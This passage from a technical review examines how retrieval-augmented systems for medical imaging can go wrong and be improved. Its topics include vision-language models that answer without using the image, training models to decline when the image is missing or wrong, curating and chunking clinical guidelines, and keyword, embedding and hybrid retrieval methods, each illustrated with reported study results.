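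*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two causes of mirage-like answers. A model may guess from the wording of the question, or it may form a false internal picture and answer from that. Better-written test questions would reduce the guessing but not the false pictures. The team could partly detect mirage-like answers from the model's internal activity. For one model on radiology questions, a simple detector was right 72% of the time on single answers and 96% when it compared matched pairs, though a working system would normally have only the single answer.

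### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image is an imperfect test of whether a model uses the X-rays it is given, because the model may behave differently without one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question the same and swapped the image. They assembled 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and tested eight open-weight systems. They swapped images for the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding is present.

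Suppose a model correctly answers that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the researchers then replace the image with another patient's X-ray. A perfect reader would always change the answer to no if the new X-ray shows no pneumonia, and would always keep it if the new X-ray also shows pneumonia. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed, for the six systems that received images.

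| System | New X-ray has the opposite label | New X-ray has the same label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, an image classifier | 60% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 54% | 22% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15% | 14% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The top four systems used the image, but they kept about half of their answers when the correct answer had reversed. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label had changed. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55% on the full set of questions, higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

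False findings were common even when the systems were given the right X-ray. On a separate set of 200 cases, half of which had the finding in question, the four systems that used the image reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays that didn't show it. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on this set, and the eight systems scored 50% to 73%.

When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, MedGemma 1.5 answered yes only 8% of the time. In that setup, a lost image would mostly lead to missed findings, not the invented disease that Asadi and colleagues observed. The models differ, but the form of the question may matter too, because a model can default to no on a yes-or-no question, while a request for a description encourages it to supply something to describe. A system that uses both checkboxes and free text could therefore miss some findings and invent others.

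### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Training examples normally pair a question with a suitable image, so models are never penalised for answering when the image is missing or wrong. The team paired each training question separately with four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model had to answer when shown the correct image and decline when shown any of the others. An earlier training stage taught it to match questions with their images.

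Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the share of ungrounded answers to blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where the problem remained.

| Image supplied | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | Ungrounded answers | 74% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Ungrounded answers | 24% | 4% |
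| Wrong image, same kind | Ungrounded answers | 38% | 24% |
| Correct image | Needless refusals | 3% | 15% |

A wrong image of the same kind might be another patient's chest X-ray, filed under the wrong name. Suppose ten of a hospital's 1,000 uploads are such mix-ups. The original model would answer about four of the ten as if the image were right, and the trained model would answer two or three. But training would also raise the number of needless refusals from about 26 to 147. The rate of needless refusals varied from 3.5% to 25% between training runs, so a developer would have to measure it for each new version.

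Training on the altered images was essential. Training the model only on valid images raised the rate of ungrounded answers from 45% to 96%. Qmed Asia also trained its model only on valid images, so its fine-tuning could carry a similar risk, though its task was different and its study did not test for this. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate of ungrounded answers at 77%. Prompting the original model to abstain lowered the rate to 7%, but it then refused 38% of the valid images.

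### Checks before the search

Ordinary software can catch a missing image without retraining the model, by checking that the file has arrived, opens and isn't blank before calling the model. Hospital scans usually come as DICOM files, which store the patient's identity and the type of scan with the image. The software can compare these with the patient's record and the examination the clinician selected. This is a better defence against patient mix-ups than asking a model to notice them from the image. A phone photograph of a rash lacks such data, so a classifier would have to check the type of image and the clinician would have to confirm whose it is.

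These checks don't help if a later step drops the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest also comparing the model's answers with and without the image, and report that a related system for heart images reduced its mirage rate to zero with such comparisons and other cross-checks. If the descriptions written with and without the image are nearly the same, the system can stop and ask for review. The comparison takes extra computing and can raise false alarms, because the description of a normal X-ray may closely match one the model invents without the image.

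The description should also give the uncertainty for each field, for example as "present", "absent" or "cannot tell", and the query should keep that wording. The model's own confidence scores are a poor basis for these labels. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98% across systems. When the researchers blacked out the marked finding, some of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers changed and others stayed the same. Its confidence was slightly higher for those that stayed the same.

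A second model can look for disagreements between the report and the image, or between parts of the report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) gives a language model the report and a score for each disease from the image. The language model flags a disease if its score is high but the report leaves it out or mentions it only as a possibility. These two error types don't include invented findings. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compares a report's findings with its conclusion and looks for mismatches in side, site or severity. This can catch a contradiction, but not an error that appears in both parts.

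Contradictions can also arise when someone corrects only part of a description. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), researchers edited the reasoning of two medical models and gave it back to them. The final answer followed edits to whether a finding was present 42% of the time in one model and 72% in the other, but followed edits to which side it was on only 3% and 26% of the time. If a clinician changes "left" to "right" in one field, the software should therefore check the other fields rather than rely on the model to update them.

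The clinician should see the image next to the description and confirm or correct each field before the search runs. For a lung nodule, the screen should highlight number, size and density. Confirmation takes time and works only if the clinician can read the image. A family doctor may not be able to tell whether a retinal photograph really shows the fatty deposits listed in its description. Even the two radiologists in the X-ray study agreed in only 81% of the 200 cases.

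A box around each finding would make checking easier, but fine-tuning can remove a model's ability to draw one. After Chen and colleagues trained a model only on text answers, it produced no usable box in 418 requests. When they added examples with correct boxes, about 15% of the training data, the model could draw boxes again, and they were more accurate than those of any untuned model in the study. The accuracy of its answers changed little.

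## Building the guideline knowledge base

An accurate image description can still lead to bad advice if the knowledge base lacks the right guideline, keeps an old version of it, or stores a recommendation without its exceptions. Curators choose the documents, label them, and withdraw them when they expire. Engineers convert the documents into searchable passages.

### Choosing and labelling guidelines

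AskCPG's developers could start with Malaysia's national guidelines. Other hospitals may have to choose between conflicting guidelines, such as the American and international rules for a 7 mm nodule. Some guidance is also specific to one population. *Pulmonary nodules* describes C-Lung-RADS, which sorts nodules by risk, but the system draws on CT scans of Chinese patients and still needs testing elsewhere. A single hospital may also need different rules for different scans. *Pulmonary nodule management* (Lam, August 2026) cites both the 2017 Fleischner guideline and Lung-RADS v2022, the American College of Radiology's system for screening scans.

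Including every available document would add a lot of text that rarely helps. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) obtained 2,164 documents from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main guideline body in the United Kingdom. They kept only the 300 broad clinical guidelines, leaving out documents such as appraisals of individual drugs and devices. The 300 guidelines still averaged 9,611 words each.

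*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can become outdated between revisions, which are often years apart. It contrasts them with *BMJ Best Practice* and UpToDate, reference works that their publishers update continuously. A hospital could add one of these to the knowledge base, but it would then have to decide whether to follow the reference work or the guideline when the two differ.

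Each passage needs its own labels, because the search may return it without the rest of the document. For the lung nodule case, they might look like this:

| Label | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Issuing body and country | Fleischner Society; international |
| Version and date | 2017 |
| Status | Current; replaces the 2005 rules for solid nodules and the 2013 rules for subsolid ones |
| Patient group | Adults of 35 and over with an incidental nodule |
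| Exclusions | Screening, known cancer, weakened immune system |
| Strength of evidence | The printed grade, with the name of the grading scale |
| Source | Page, table and row in the original document |
| Approval | Name of the approving clinician, and the date |

The name of the scale matters because different bodies grade evidence differently, so a "1" from one is not necessarily a "1" from another.

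A named clinician who knows the specialty should approve each passage after comparing it with the original page. A clinician who checked only the converted text would miss a table row that the software had dropped. The hospital should also archive withdrawn versions and exclude them from the search, so that it can later establish which text a clinician saw on a given day.

### Removing superseded text

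An outdated passage can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected official recommendations that had later changed, such as routine beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of their medical questions correctly without any documents. When given one genuine but outdated document per question, it got 74 of them wrong.

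The usual instruction to answer from the passages makes models more likely to abandon a correct answer when a passage is outdated. In two open models, an outdated document overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers without an instruction to follow it, and 66% and 75% with one. Models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they use retrieved text well when it is current.

Adding a date to each passage helps little. In one study, researchers asked models about each of 50 expired recommendations twice, once with a date before it expired and once with a date after. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and another in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The researchers also tried ranking newer documents higher,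 which reduced errors by only 5 to 10 percentage points and could favour the old document if the dates were wrong. Removing expired text from the search is therefore safer, with an explicit end date recorded in case a copy survives.

The search itself is unlikely to pick the right version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a version-tracking search that answered 90% of questions correctly on a non-clinical test of documents with several versions, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Such a search is most useful for questions about what changed, whereas a clinician treating a patient normally needs only the current text.

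Working out which guideline replaces which also takes care. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) traced 1,266 direct revisions of guidelines. It counted a later document on the same topic as a replacement only if there was positive evidence, such as a statement that it updated the earlier one. Usable full text of both versions was available for only 379 of the revisions, which is a good reason for hospitals to save their own copies.

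Current documents can also contain outdated rules. A search for a 4 mm nodule could return the sentence where Masci and colleagues mention the old 4 mm follow-up threshold, and a model might mistake it for current advice. Curators should label such background passages or leave them out.

### From a PDF to passages

A PDF mainly records where characters go on a page. It often doesn't record which numbers belong to which table column, so the conversion software has to work that out. The usual steps are:

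1. Read the text from the file, or use character recognition if the pages are scans.
2. Mark each part of the page as a heading, paragraph, list, table or flowchart.
3. Split the document into passages and attach the labels.
4. Check the passages against the original pages.

The first two steps are much easier when the publisher provides structured files. Lewis and colleagues downloaded the NICE guidelines on 16 July 2025 as XML, a format that marks headings and tables explicitly. They split the text at headings, divided passages longer than 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) at natural breaks, and merged those shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours, producing 10,195 passages. A hospital using the system would have to repeat the download regularly to keep the guidelines current.

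Without such files, preparing the guidelines may take a lot of manual work. For its hepatitis C system, *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (2025) used a version of the European guideline in which people had removed page headers and reference numbers by hand and rewritten tables of drug interactions as lists. This is feasible for one guideline but laborious for 300.

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it every few hundred characters. Suppose the software reads the Fleischner table for single solid nodules from left to right and cuts it like this:

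| Passage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Solid nodules, single. Under 6 mm; 6–8 mm; over 8 mm. Low risk: nothing routine; |
| 2 | repeat CT after 6–12 months, perhaps again at 18–24 months; at 3 months, consider CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample. |
| 3 | Not for screening, weakened immune systems or known cancer. |

A query about a single solid 7 mm nodule in a low-risk patient matches the first passage best, but the only advice in that passage is "nothing routine", which applies to nodules under 6 mm. The second passage contains the correct interval but not the nodule size it applies to. The third has the exceptions but doesn't mention nodules, so the search probably won't return it. Developers often repeat the end of each passage at the start of the next. This can restore a sentence split between two passages, but the repeated text rarely includes the column headings.

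A better passage would contain the whole row, with each value next to its heading, such as "Single solid nodule, low risk. Under 6 mm: no routine follow-up. 6–8 mm: repeat CT after 6–12 months", and so on. It would also repeat the exceptions from a footnote and the age limit from another page.

Small medical studies favour splitting text by meaning over cutting it at a fixed length. Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, asked 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery and changed only the splitting method. With a method that placed boundaries where the meaning shifted and added short headings, 87% of answers were at least somewhat accurate. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives the figure for fixed-length cutting as 50%. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented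 Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* (2026), splitting a textbook by meaning retrieved the right text for all ten questions, while fixed-length cutting did so for eight, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The advantage may not hold for every kind of document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that splitting by meaning doesn't consistently beat fixed-length splitting on ordinary documents, where topics change gradually. Splitting by meaning also isn't designed to solve the table problem, because it compares neighbouring sentences, and a table value depends on a heading that may be far away in the extracted text.

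### Passages that follow the document's structure

Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, tested splitting by layout on 26 guidelines from nine sources, including NICE, the World Health Organization and Chinese medical bodies. The collection had 3,619 pages in 16 specialties. Eighteen documents were in English and eight in Chinese, and some were scans. The software built four kinds of passage:

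- **Section:** a heading and the paragraphs under it.
- **Table row:** one row, with the column headings and the table's caption.
- **Flowchart step:** one arrow, with the boxes it connects and any condition on it.
- **Recommendation:** a paragraph with a grade of evidence or wording typical of a recommendation, plus its section heading.

This gave 21,662 passages. Lin and Du wrote 199 clinical questions, of which 101 depended on ordinary text, 83 on a table and 15 on a flowchart. For each question they recorded a gold page and a gold element, such as the paragraph or table that contains the answer. The table shows how often a hybrid search, which combines word matching and embeddings, found these. The last column gives the average amount of text in the top five results.

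| Type of passage | Gold page first | Gold page in top five | Gold element first | Gold element in top five | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length, 500 characters | 46% | 80% | – | – | 2,499 |
| Split at headings | 59% | 87% | – | – | 2,121 |
| Whole page | 62% | 89% | – | – | 12,111 |
| Single element, no context | 45% | 79% | 24% | 49% | 2,105 |
| Four structured kinds | 67% | 88% | 38% | 54% | 3,222 |

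The structured passages clearly beat fixed-length cutting at finding the right page. They did about as well as whole pages while giving the language model roughly a quarter as much text. But splitting at headings, which is much simpler, did just as well on the top-five measure. With a limit of 4,000 characters, it found the right page for 93% of questions, compared with 89% for the structured passages. A developer who only needs the right page could start with headings.

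The extra structure helps most with tables. The gold element was in the top five for 75% of the table questions, against 51% when the search used single elements without context. For ordinary text, the structured passages did worse, at 44% against 54%, because a long section can obscure the relevant paragraph. In one case, the advice on chemotherapy after surgery was in a longer section that the search ranked 22nd. Overall, the share of questions with the gold element in the top five rose from 49% to 54%. That gain could be due to chance, although the gold element ranked significantly higher on average.

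The table result is also less precise than it looks because the gold identifiers appear to belong to whole tables rather than rows. Retrieving the wrong row of the right table could therefore count as a hit. For the lung nodule, the search could return the advice for several nodules instead of one. The row passages include headings and captions, but Lin and Du don't describe attaching footnotes, where the Fleischner table lists its exclusions.

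The search did badly on flowchart questions, finding the gold element in the top five for only two of 15 (13%). The main reason is that Lin and Du built flowchart passages for only one guideline, an English one from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). None of the Chinese flowchart questions had the gold element in the top five, and the relevant text for one of them, about short-term insulin treatment, ranked 67th. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well flowchart passages work once they exist.

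Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. The system failed on a question comparing drugs for two types of lung cancer because the answer lay on two branches of a flowchart and no passage covered both.

Lin and Du generated the 199 questions from information-rich passages, so real queries may be harder. They manually checked 40 of them. The questions were also typed sentences, not image descriptions. The study measures only retrieval, not whether a language model would answer correctly from the passages or whether clinicians would find the results useful.

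### Storing whole pages as images

Another way to keep tables and flowcharts intact is to store guideline pages as images instead of extracting their text. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes Oph-Guid-RAG, which stores 305 eye guidelines as 7,001 page images. These are images of the guidelines, not of patients. A model converts each page into an embedding, the search compares these with the embedding of a typed question, and a vision-language model reads the closest matches.

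Chen, Cui and Cao tested the system on 78 eye-related prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote scoring rules for. The system scored 0.55 overall, about the same as GPT-5.2 without guidelines (0.56) and below GPT-5.4 (0.59). On the 16 hardest prompts, it scored 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.2 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Its answers to these prompts were more accurate than either model's but less complete, scoring 0.05 on completeness compared with about 0.1 for the others. With only 16 prompts, a few answers could account for these differences. The scores also don't cleanly measure the value of the guidelines, because the system answers without a guideline page when it finds no relevant one.

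The experiment also doesn't compare page images with text from the same guidelines. Lin and Du made that comparison with an image search model called ColPali. It put the right page in the top five for 50% of questions, compared with 89% for a text search of whole pages. Oph-Guid-RAG uses a different model, so its gap may be smaller. But it averages each page into a single embedding, which may lose some of the detail in a crowded table.

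Page images are easy to update, since staff only have to replace the file and index the new pages. But a page with recommendations for several patient groups is hard to label precisely, and a retrieved page still leaves out exceptions printed on other pages. *Oph-Guid-RAG* also warns that its collection may miss recent updates and regional differences. A hospital could search the text and then show the clinician an image of the original page, which would make conversion errors easier to spot.

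### Decision graphs and executable rules

A flowchart can also become a decision graph, in which arrows with conditions connect boxes for decisions and treatments. Software can then follow a patient's path through the graph instead of searching for similar text.

In *Guideline2Graph*, Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026) built such a graph from a long prostate cancer guideline. Their software separates pages with decisions from pages with references and other material, then divides the decision pages into sections. A vision-language model builds a graph for each section, starting from the section's entry points. The software then joins the graphs by merging duplicate boxes. Each box keeps a link to the section it came from.

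The combined graph contained 49 of the 56 arrows in a reference graph that human reviewers had checked, a recall of 87.5%. An earlier method found nine. But the new graph had 71 arrows, so 22 of them, almost a third, did not match the reference. An extra arrow could lead to a treatment that the guideline doesn't recommend for that patient, so an expert would have to check every arrow. The test covered a single guideline, version 4.2024 from the NCCN, and each new version would need another check.

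*PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) went further and turned five British cancer flowcharts into executable rules. A model reads each flowchart, including its colours, and ordinary software lists every path through it. The number of paths ranges from three for skin cancer to 234 for lung cancer. A language model then checks whether a computer could evaluate each box from a patient's record, and writes the rules in Clinical Quality Language, a standard language for medical logic. A compiler checks the syntax.

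All the rule sets compiled, but this shows only that the code was valid. In the best of three model configurations, 89 of the 182 boxes (49%) passed the check for precise, computable rules. Where a rule is not computable, the software inserts "false" and flags the box for review. Without that review, the system treats the patient as not meeting the condition.

Many of the problems were in the flowcharts themselves. One lung cancer box refers to patients at "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. Red boxes mark deadlines at days 28 and 49, but no written rule explains them. The colorectal flowchart is inconsistent about the threshold for a stool test, an error that a team at NHS England found independently. Abioye and colleagues report 544 such findings for clinical review. That total combines three runs on the same five flowcharts, so it counts some problems more than once.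 Results varied widely between runs, and one configuration passed only 6% of the boxes, so the number of findings depends heavily on the model.

The researchers then ran the rules on 25 invented patients and got the expected result for 18. The other seven results came with requests for human review. Curators also have to maintain a dictionary of approved medical codes by hand, because the rules need it to find diagnoses and tests in a patient's record.

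The table below compares the four ways of storing a guideline. The studies measured accuracy, not staff time, so the last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Form | What it preserves | What it can lose | Work after a revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured text passages | Wording, headings and table rows | Colours, arrows and distant exceptions | Convert the new document; check tables and labels |
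| Page images | The full layout of each page | Links between pages | Replace and index the pages; check labels |
| Decision graph | The order of decisions, even across pages | Exact wording and some branches | Rebuild the graph; check every box and arrow |
| Executable rules | Conditions that a computer can test | Conditions that need judgement | The same checks as for a graph, plus medical codes and test patients |

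For most guidelines, structured text with a link to the page image is probably the best starting point. Graphs and rules are better suited to a few frequently used flowcharts with clear thresholds, where expert checking is worth the effort. A hospital that stores the same guideline in several forms has to update them together, or a search could return the new text while the rules still follow the old flowchart.

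## Making a query and retrieving passages

The system needs a query that will find the right passage in the knowledge base. Most of the query's words come from the image description. But even a good description can work poorly as a query, because it may include findings unrelated to the clinician's question and it leaves out facts about the patient.

### From description to query

Suppose the accident patient's scan shows a broken rib as well as the 7 mm nodule. A developer could build the query in five ways, or combine several of them.

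| Method | Query | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the whole description | "CT. Chest. One solid nodule, 7 mm. Fracture of left sixth rib. Significance: uncertain" | Passages on ribs compete with passages on nodules |
| Send chosen fields | "Chest CT, one solid nodule, 7 mm" | The developer has to choose the fields in advance |
| Rewrite it as a clinical question | "What follow-up does a 52-year-old need for a single solid 7 mm lung nodule found by chance on CT?" | The model that rewrites it may add or drop a detail |
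| Write one query per finding | "Follow-up of single solid lung nodule, 7 mm" and "Treatment of single rib fracture" | Related findings may end up in separate queries |
| Map findings to standard codes | R91.1, the American diagnosis code for a solitary lung nodule | The code gives neither size nor density |

Sending the whole description as one query is reasonable for a retinal photograph with one diagnosis, but a chest scan often shows several unrelated findings. With one query per finding, a nodule and a rib abnormality each get their own results. The software still has to keep related findings together, since a nodule with enlarged lymph nodes is more worrying than a nodule alone.

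Rewriting the query should help most when the description and the guideline use different words, but the evidence is mixed. Oph-Guid-RAG, the system that stores eye guidelines as page images, splits a typed question into at most three parts and writes one or two queries for each part that needs a guideline. When Chen and colleagues switched off the rewriting, accuracy rose slightly across all 78 test prompts, from 0.62 to 0.64, but fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on the 16 hardest. Completeness improved in both cases. The samples are small, but a narrower query may well find more precise evidence while missing other pages that a full answer needs.

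Standard codes get around the problem of synonyms, because "solitary nodule" and "coin lesion" lead to the same code. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for imaging referrals that assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases before it looks up evidence. Codes only help if curators have put the same codes on the guideline passages, and software can also assign the wrong one. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (Pambudi and Menolascina, 2025) cites one system with a lookup step that found the right code for all 100 single-term conditions in a test, and another that managed only 17.6% on emergency department notes. A short finding such as "solitary lung nodule" is closer to the single-term conditions. The code should still be used alongside the text query, not in place of it, because the Fleischner rules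 depend on the nodule's size, which the code doesn't record.

Software can search the patient's record for details that the image lacks and ask the clinician for the rest. Only some of these details belong in the query. "Incidental" and "age 52" help separate the Fleischner rules from the screening rules. But "no history of cancer" may bring up passages about cancer patients, since searches often handle negation badly. The system can use such facts to filter the passages, or give them directly to the model that writes the recommendation.

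### Matching words

The standard method of keyword search is BM25, which gives each passage a score for the query words it contains:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

The sum runs over the query words t. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and L̄ is the average length. The developer sets k₁ and b, often to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words:

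IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a knowledge base of 10,000 passages, "nodule" might occur in 100 and "patient" in 8,000. Their weights would be 4.6 and 0.22, so a match on "nodule" would count about 20 times as much. Repeating a word has a limited effect, so in a passage of average length, ten mentions of "nodule" score only about twice as much as one. The length term keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

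BM25 is good at matching exact terms, such as drug names and "subsolid". It doesn't account for synonyms, so "ground glass" in the query doesn't raise the score of a passage that uses only "subsolid".

### Matching meaning

Embedding search can match different words with similar meanings. A model turns each passage into an embedding in advance and does the same with the query when it arrives. The software then compares the query's embedding q with each passage's embedding p, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

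cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

Which method works better depends on the texts. *M3Retrieve* (Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested ten search methods on medical queries that combine an image with text. It scored each method from 0 to 100 on how high it ranked the relevant items within the first ten results. For matching a patient's long query to its summary, BM25 scored 18 and NV-Embed, a text embedding model, scored 90. For matching a patient to a published case report, BM25 scored 11.5 and NV-Embed 11.0. None of the collections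 consisted of guidelines, so a hospital would have to compare the methods on its own documents.

### Combining the two rankings

A hybrid search can't simply add the two scores, because a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

The constant k is usually 60. The example below uses invented ranks for the query "single solid lung nodule, 7 mm, incidental".

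| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleischner row for one solid nodule | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 | 0.0323 |
| Fleischner row for several solid nodules | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.0320 |
| Rule for nodules found in screening | 5 | 1 | 1/65 + 1/61 | 0.0318 |

The correct row scores highest because both searches ranked it near the top, although neither ranked it first. This result depends on k. If k were 0, the scores would be 1.0, 1.25 and 1.2, and the correct row would come last. A larger k reduces the advantage of ranking first in one search over ranking fairly high in both.

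Fusion discards the size of the score gaps between passages. It also produces a top result even when no passage is relevant, so the fused score is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain.

### Reranking and filtering

In an ordinary embedding search, the model encodes the query and the passage separately. A reranker processes them together, so it is more likely to detect that the query concerns one nodule and the passage several. Processing every passage this way would take too long, so the reranker usually gets only the top results of the first search. *HeteroRAG*, for example, retrieves ten documents per query and keeps two after reranking.

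In Oph-Guid-RAG, GPT-5.2 judges whether each page is relevant to the question. Without this step, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.58 on all prompts and from 0.66 to 0.45 on the hardest 16. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, GPT-5.2 found no relevant page for two of the three parts of a question about drug treatment, so the system answered those parts without a guideline. A guideline system should abstain in such cases, or at least make clear that no guideline supports the answer.

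Reranking can also make results worse. *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several reranking methods on everyday images and Wikipedia articles. On one of the two datasets, results got substantially worse when a general model scored each candidate separately or compared candidates in pairs. The paper recommends having a model order the whole list at once.

A filter selects passages by their labels. For the accident patient, the software could keep only current guidelines that cover a 52-year-old with an incidental finding. If the patient had a known cancer, the filter would remove the Fleischner table and leave room in the results for the cancer guideline. The filter should run before the search, because otherwise the top five results might all be inapplicable and filtering them would leave nothing.

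A wrong word in the query pushes the right passage down the list, but a wrong filter value removes it altogether. It therefore makes sense to filter on facts from reliable sources, such as the age in the patient's record or the scan type in the image file, and to leave the model's findings in the query. If the record doesn't mention a condition, such as cancer, the software should ask the clinician and not assume that the patient never had it.

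### A retriever for radiology criteria

Pambudi and Menolascina show how much training on guidelines can improve a search for them. They used the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, which advise doctors on what scan to order. The criteria describe over 1,200 clinical situations, called variants, such as "Child with isolated nystagmus. Initial imaging." Nystagmus is involuntary eye movement, so a doctor might describe the same patient as a "6 year old boy with rapid eye movement".

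For each of 1,105 variants, a language model wrote eight descriptions of a patient, some close to the original wording and others further from it. This gave 8,840 pairs of description and variant. The researchers used them to train ColBERT, an embedding model that keeps a separate embedding for every token. It scores a passage as follows:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)

ColBERT finds the most similar passage token pⱼ for each query token qᵢ, then adds up the similarity scores. One important word can therefore still affect the score of a long passage, whereas a single embedding of the passage might average it away. During training, the model learned to score the correct variant above several randomly chosen wrong ones.

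| Search method | Correct variant first | Correct variant in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | – | 35% |
| ColBERT before training | 39.3% | 69.9% |
| ColBERT after training | 65.1% | 93.9% |

A language model then chose one of the ten variants, and the system returned the scans listed in the criteria as usually appropriate for it. When GPT-4.1 chose the variant, the set of scans matched the criteria exactly in 81% of cases, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1 without retrieval. The search ranked the correct variant first in only 65% of cases, so GPT-4.1 probably corrected many of the search's rankings. Some variants also share recommended scans, which makes a match easier.

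The retriever may not reach 93.9% in a hospital, because the test descriptions were synthetic, like the training ones, and real notes are longer and contain mistakes. Training also appears to have covered every variant in the test, so the result gives little indication of how well the retriever would find a newly added guideline.

The queries were also one-line patient narratives, not image descriptions. BM25 did badly partly because the researchers had made the narratives share few words with the criteria. An image description such as "solid nodule, 7 mm" already uses the guideline's terms, so keyword search may do much better with image descriptions. A developer could still copy the method by generating several image descriptions for each guideline row, in the format and wording that the system's vision-language model tends to produce.

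### Searching with the image itself

A system can skip the written query and search with an embedding of the image. This requires a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. CLIP, the best-known design, learns from captioned images to place each image's embedding close to that of its caption.

Such models can work well when the stored text describes images. HeteroRAG trained one on 1.1 million radiology images with reports or captions. The model put the correct text in its top five results for 79% of test images, compared with 30% for BiomedCLIP, a general medical model. Guideline passages are harder to retrieve because text such as "repeat CT after 6–12 months" describes nothing visible in the scan.

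Hu and colleagues compared image and caption queries on two sets of questions about everyday pictures. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters generated the captions. The table gives the share of queries for which the correct Wikipedia article ranked first.

| Query | Stored for each article | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Image and article text | 63.4% | 61.9% |
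| Image and caption | Image and article text | 64.4% | 62.6% |
| Caption | Image and article text | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Image | Image | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Image and caption | Image and caption | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| Image | Caption | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| Caption | Caption | 17.8% | 12.6% |

Adding a caption to the query improved the result by about one point when the store held images and article text. Adding captions to both the query and the store lowered the result by about five points compared with images alone, probably because the model described two pictures of the same thing differently. Caption queries did far worse than image queries, even when the store contained only captions.

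These results count against searching by text, but they may not apply to guidelines. Many of the questions depended on recognising an exact species or landmark, which a caption such as "a small brown bird" does not identify. A guideline search needs the type and size of a finding, which a good description can include. Guidelines also rarely contain a picture that resembles the patient's scan.

The gap between the routes is smaller on medical material. In one M3Retrieve task, the query was an image with a short text, such as its caption, and the goal was to find the related passage in Wikipedia, a research article or a textbook. The best model that used both image and text scored 45.5, compared with 43.3 for the best text-only model. The other five models that used images scored between 24 and 29, below BM25, which scored 38. So when the query includes good text, the image adds little, and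 a weak image model can make the search worse. But people wrote the text in this task, and a model's description would contain more errors.

Text can also specify which finding the clinician is asking about. If a scan shows both a nodule and a broken rib, an embedding of the whole image doesn't indicate which one matters. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, collected 86,144 pairs of images from different patients with the same kind of abnormality and used them to train BiomedCLIP to find images of similar cases. Training helped when the query was an image alone, and helped more when a short text named the finding.

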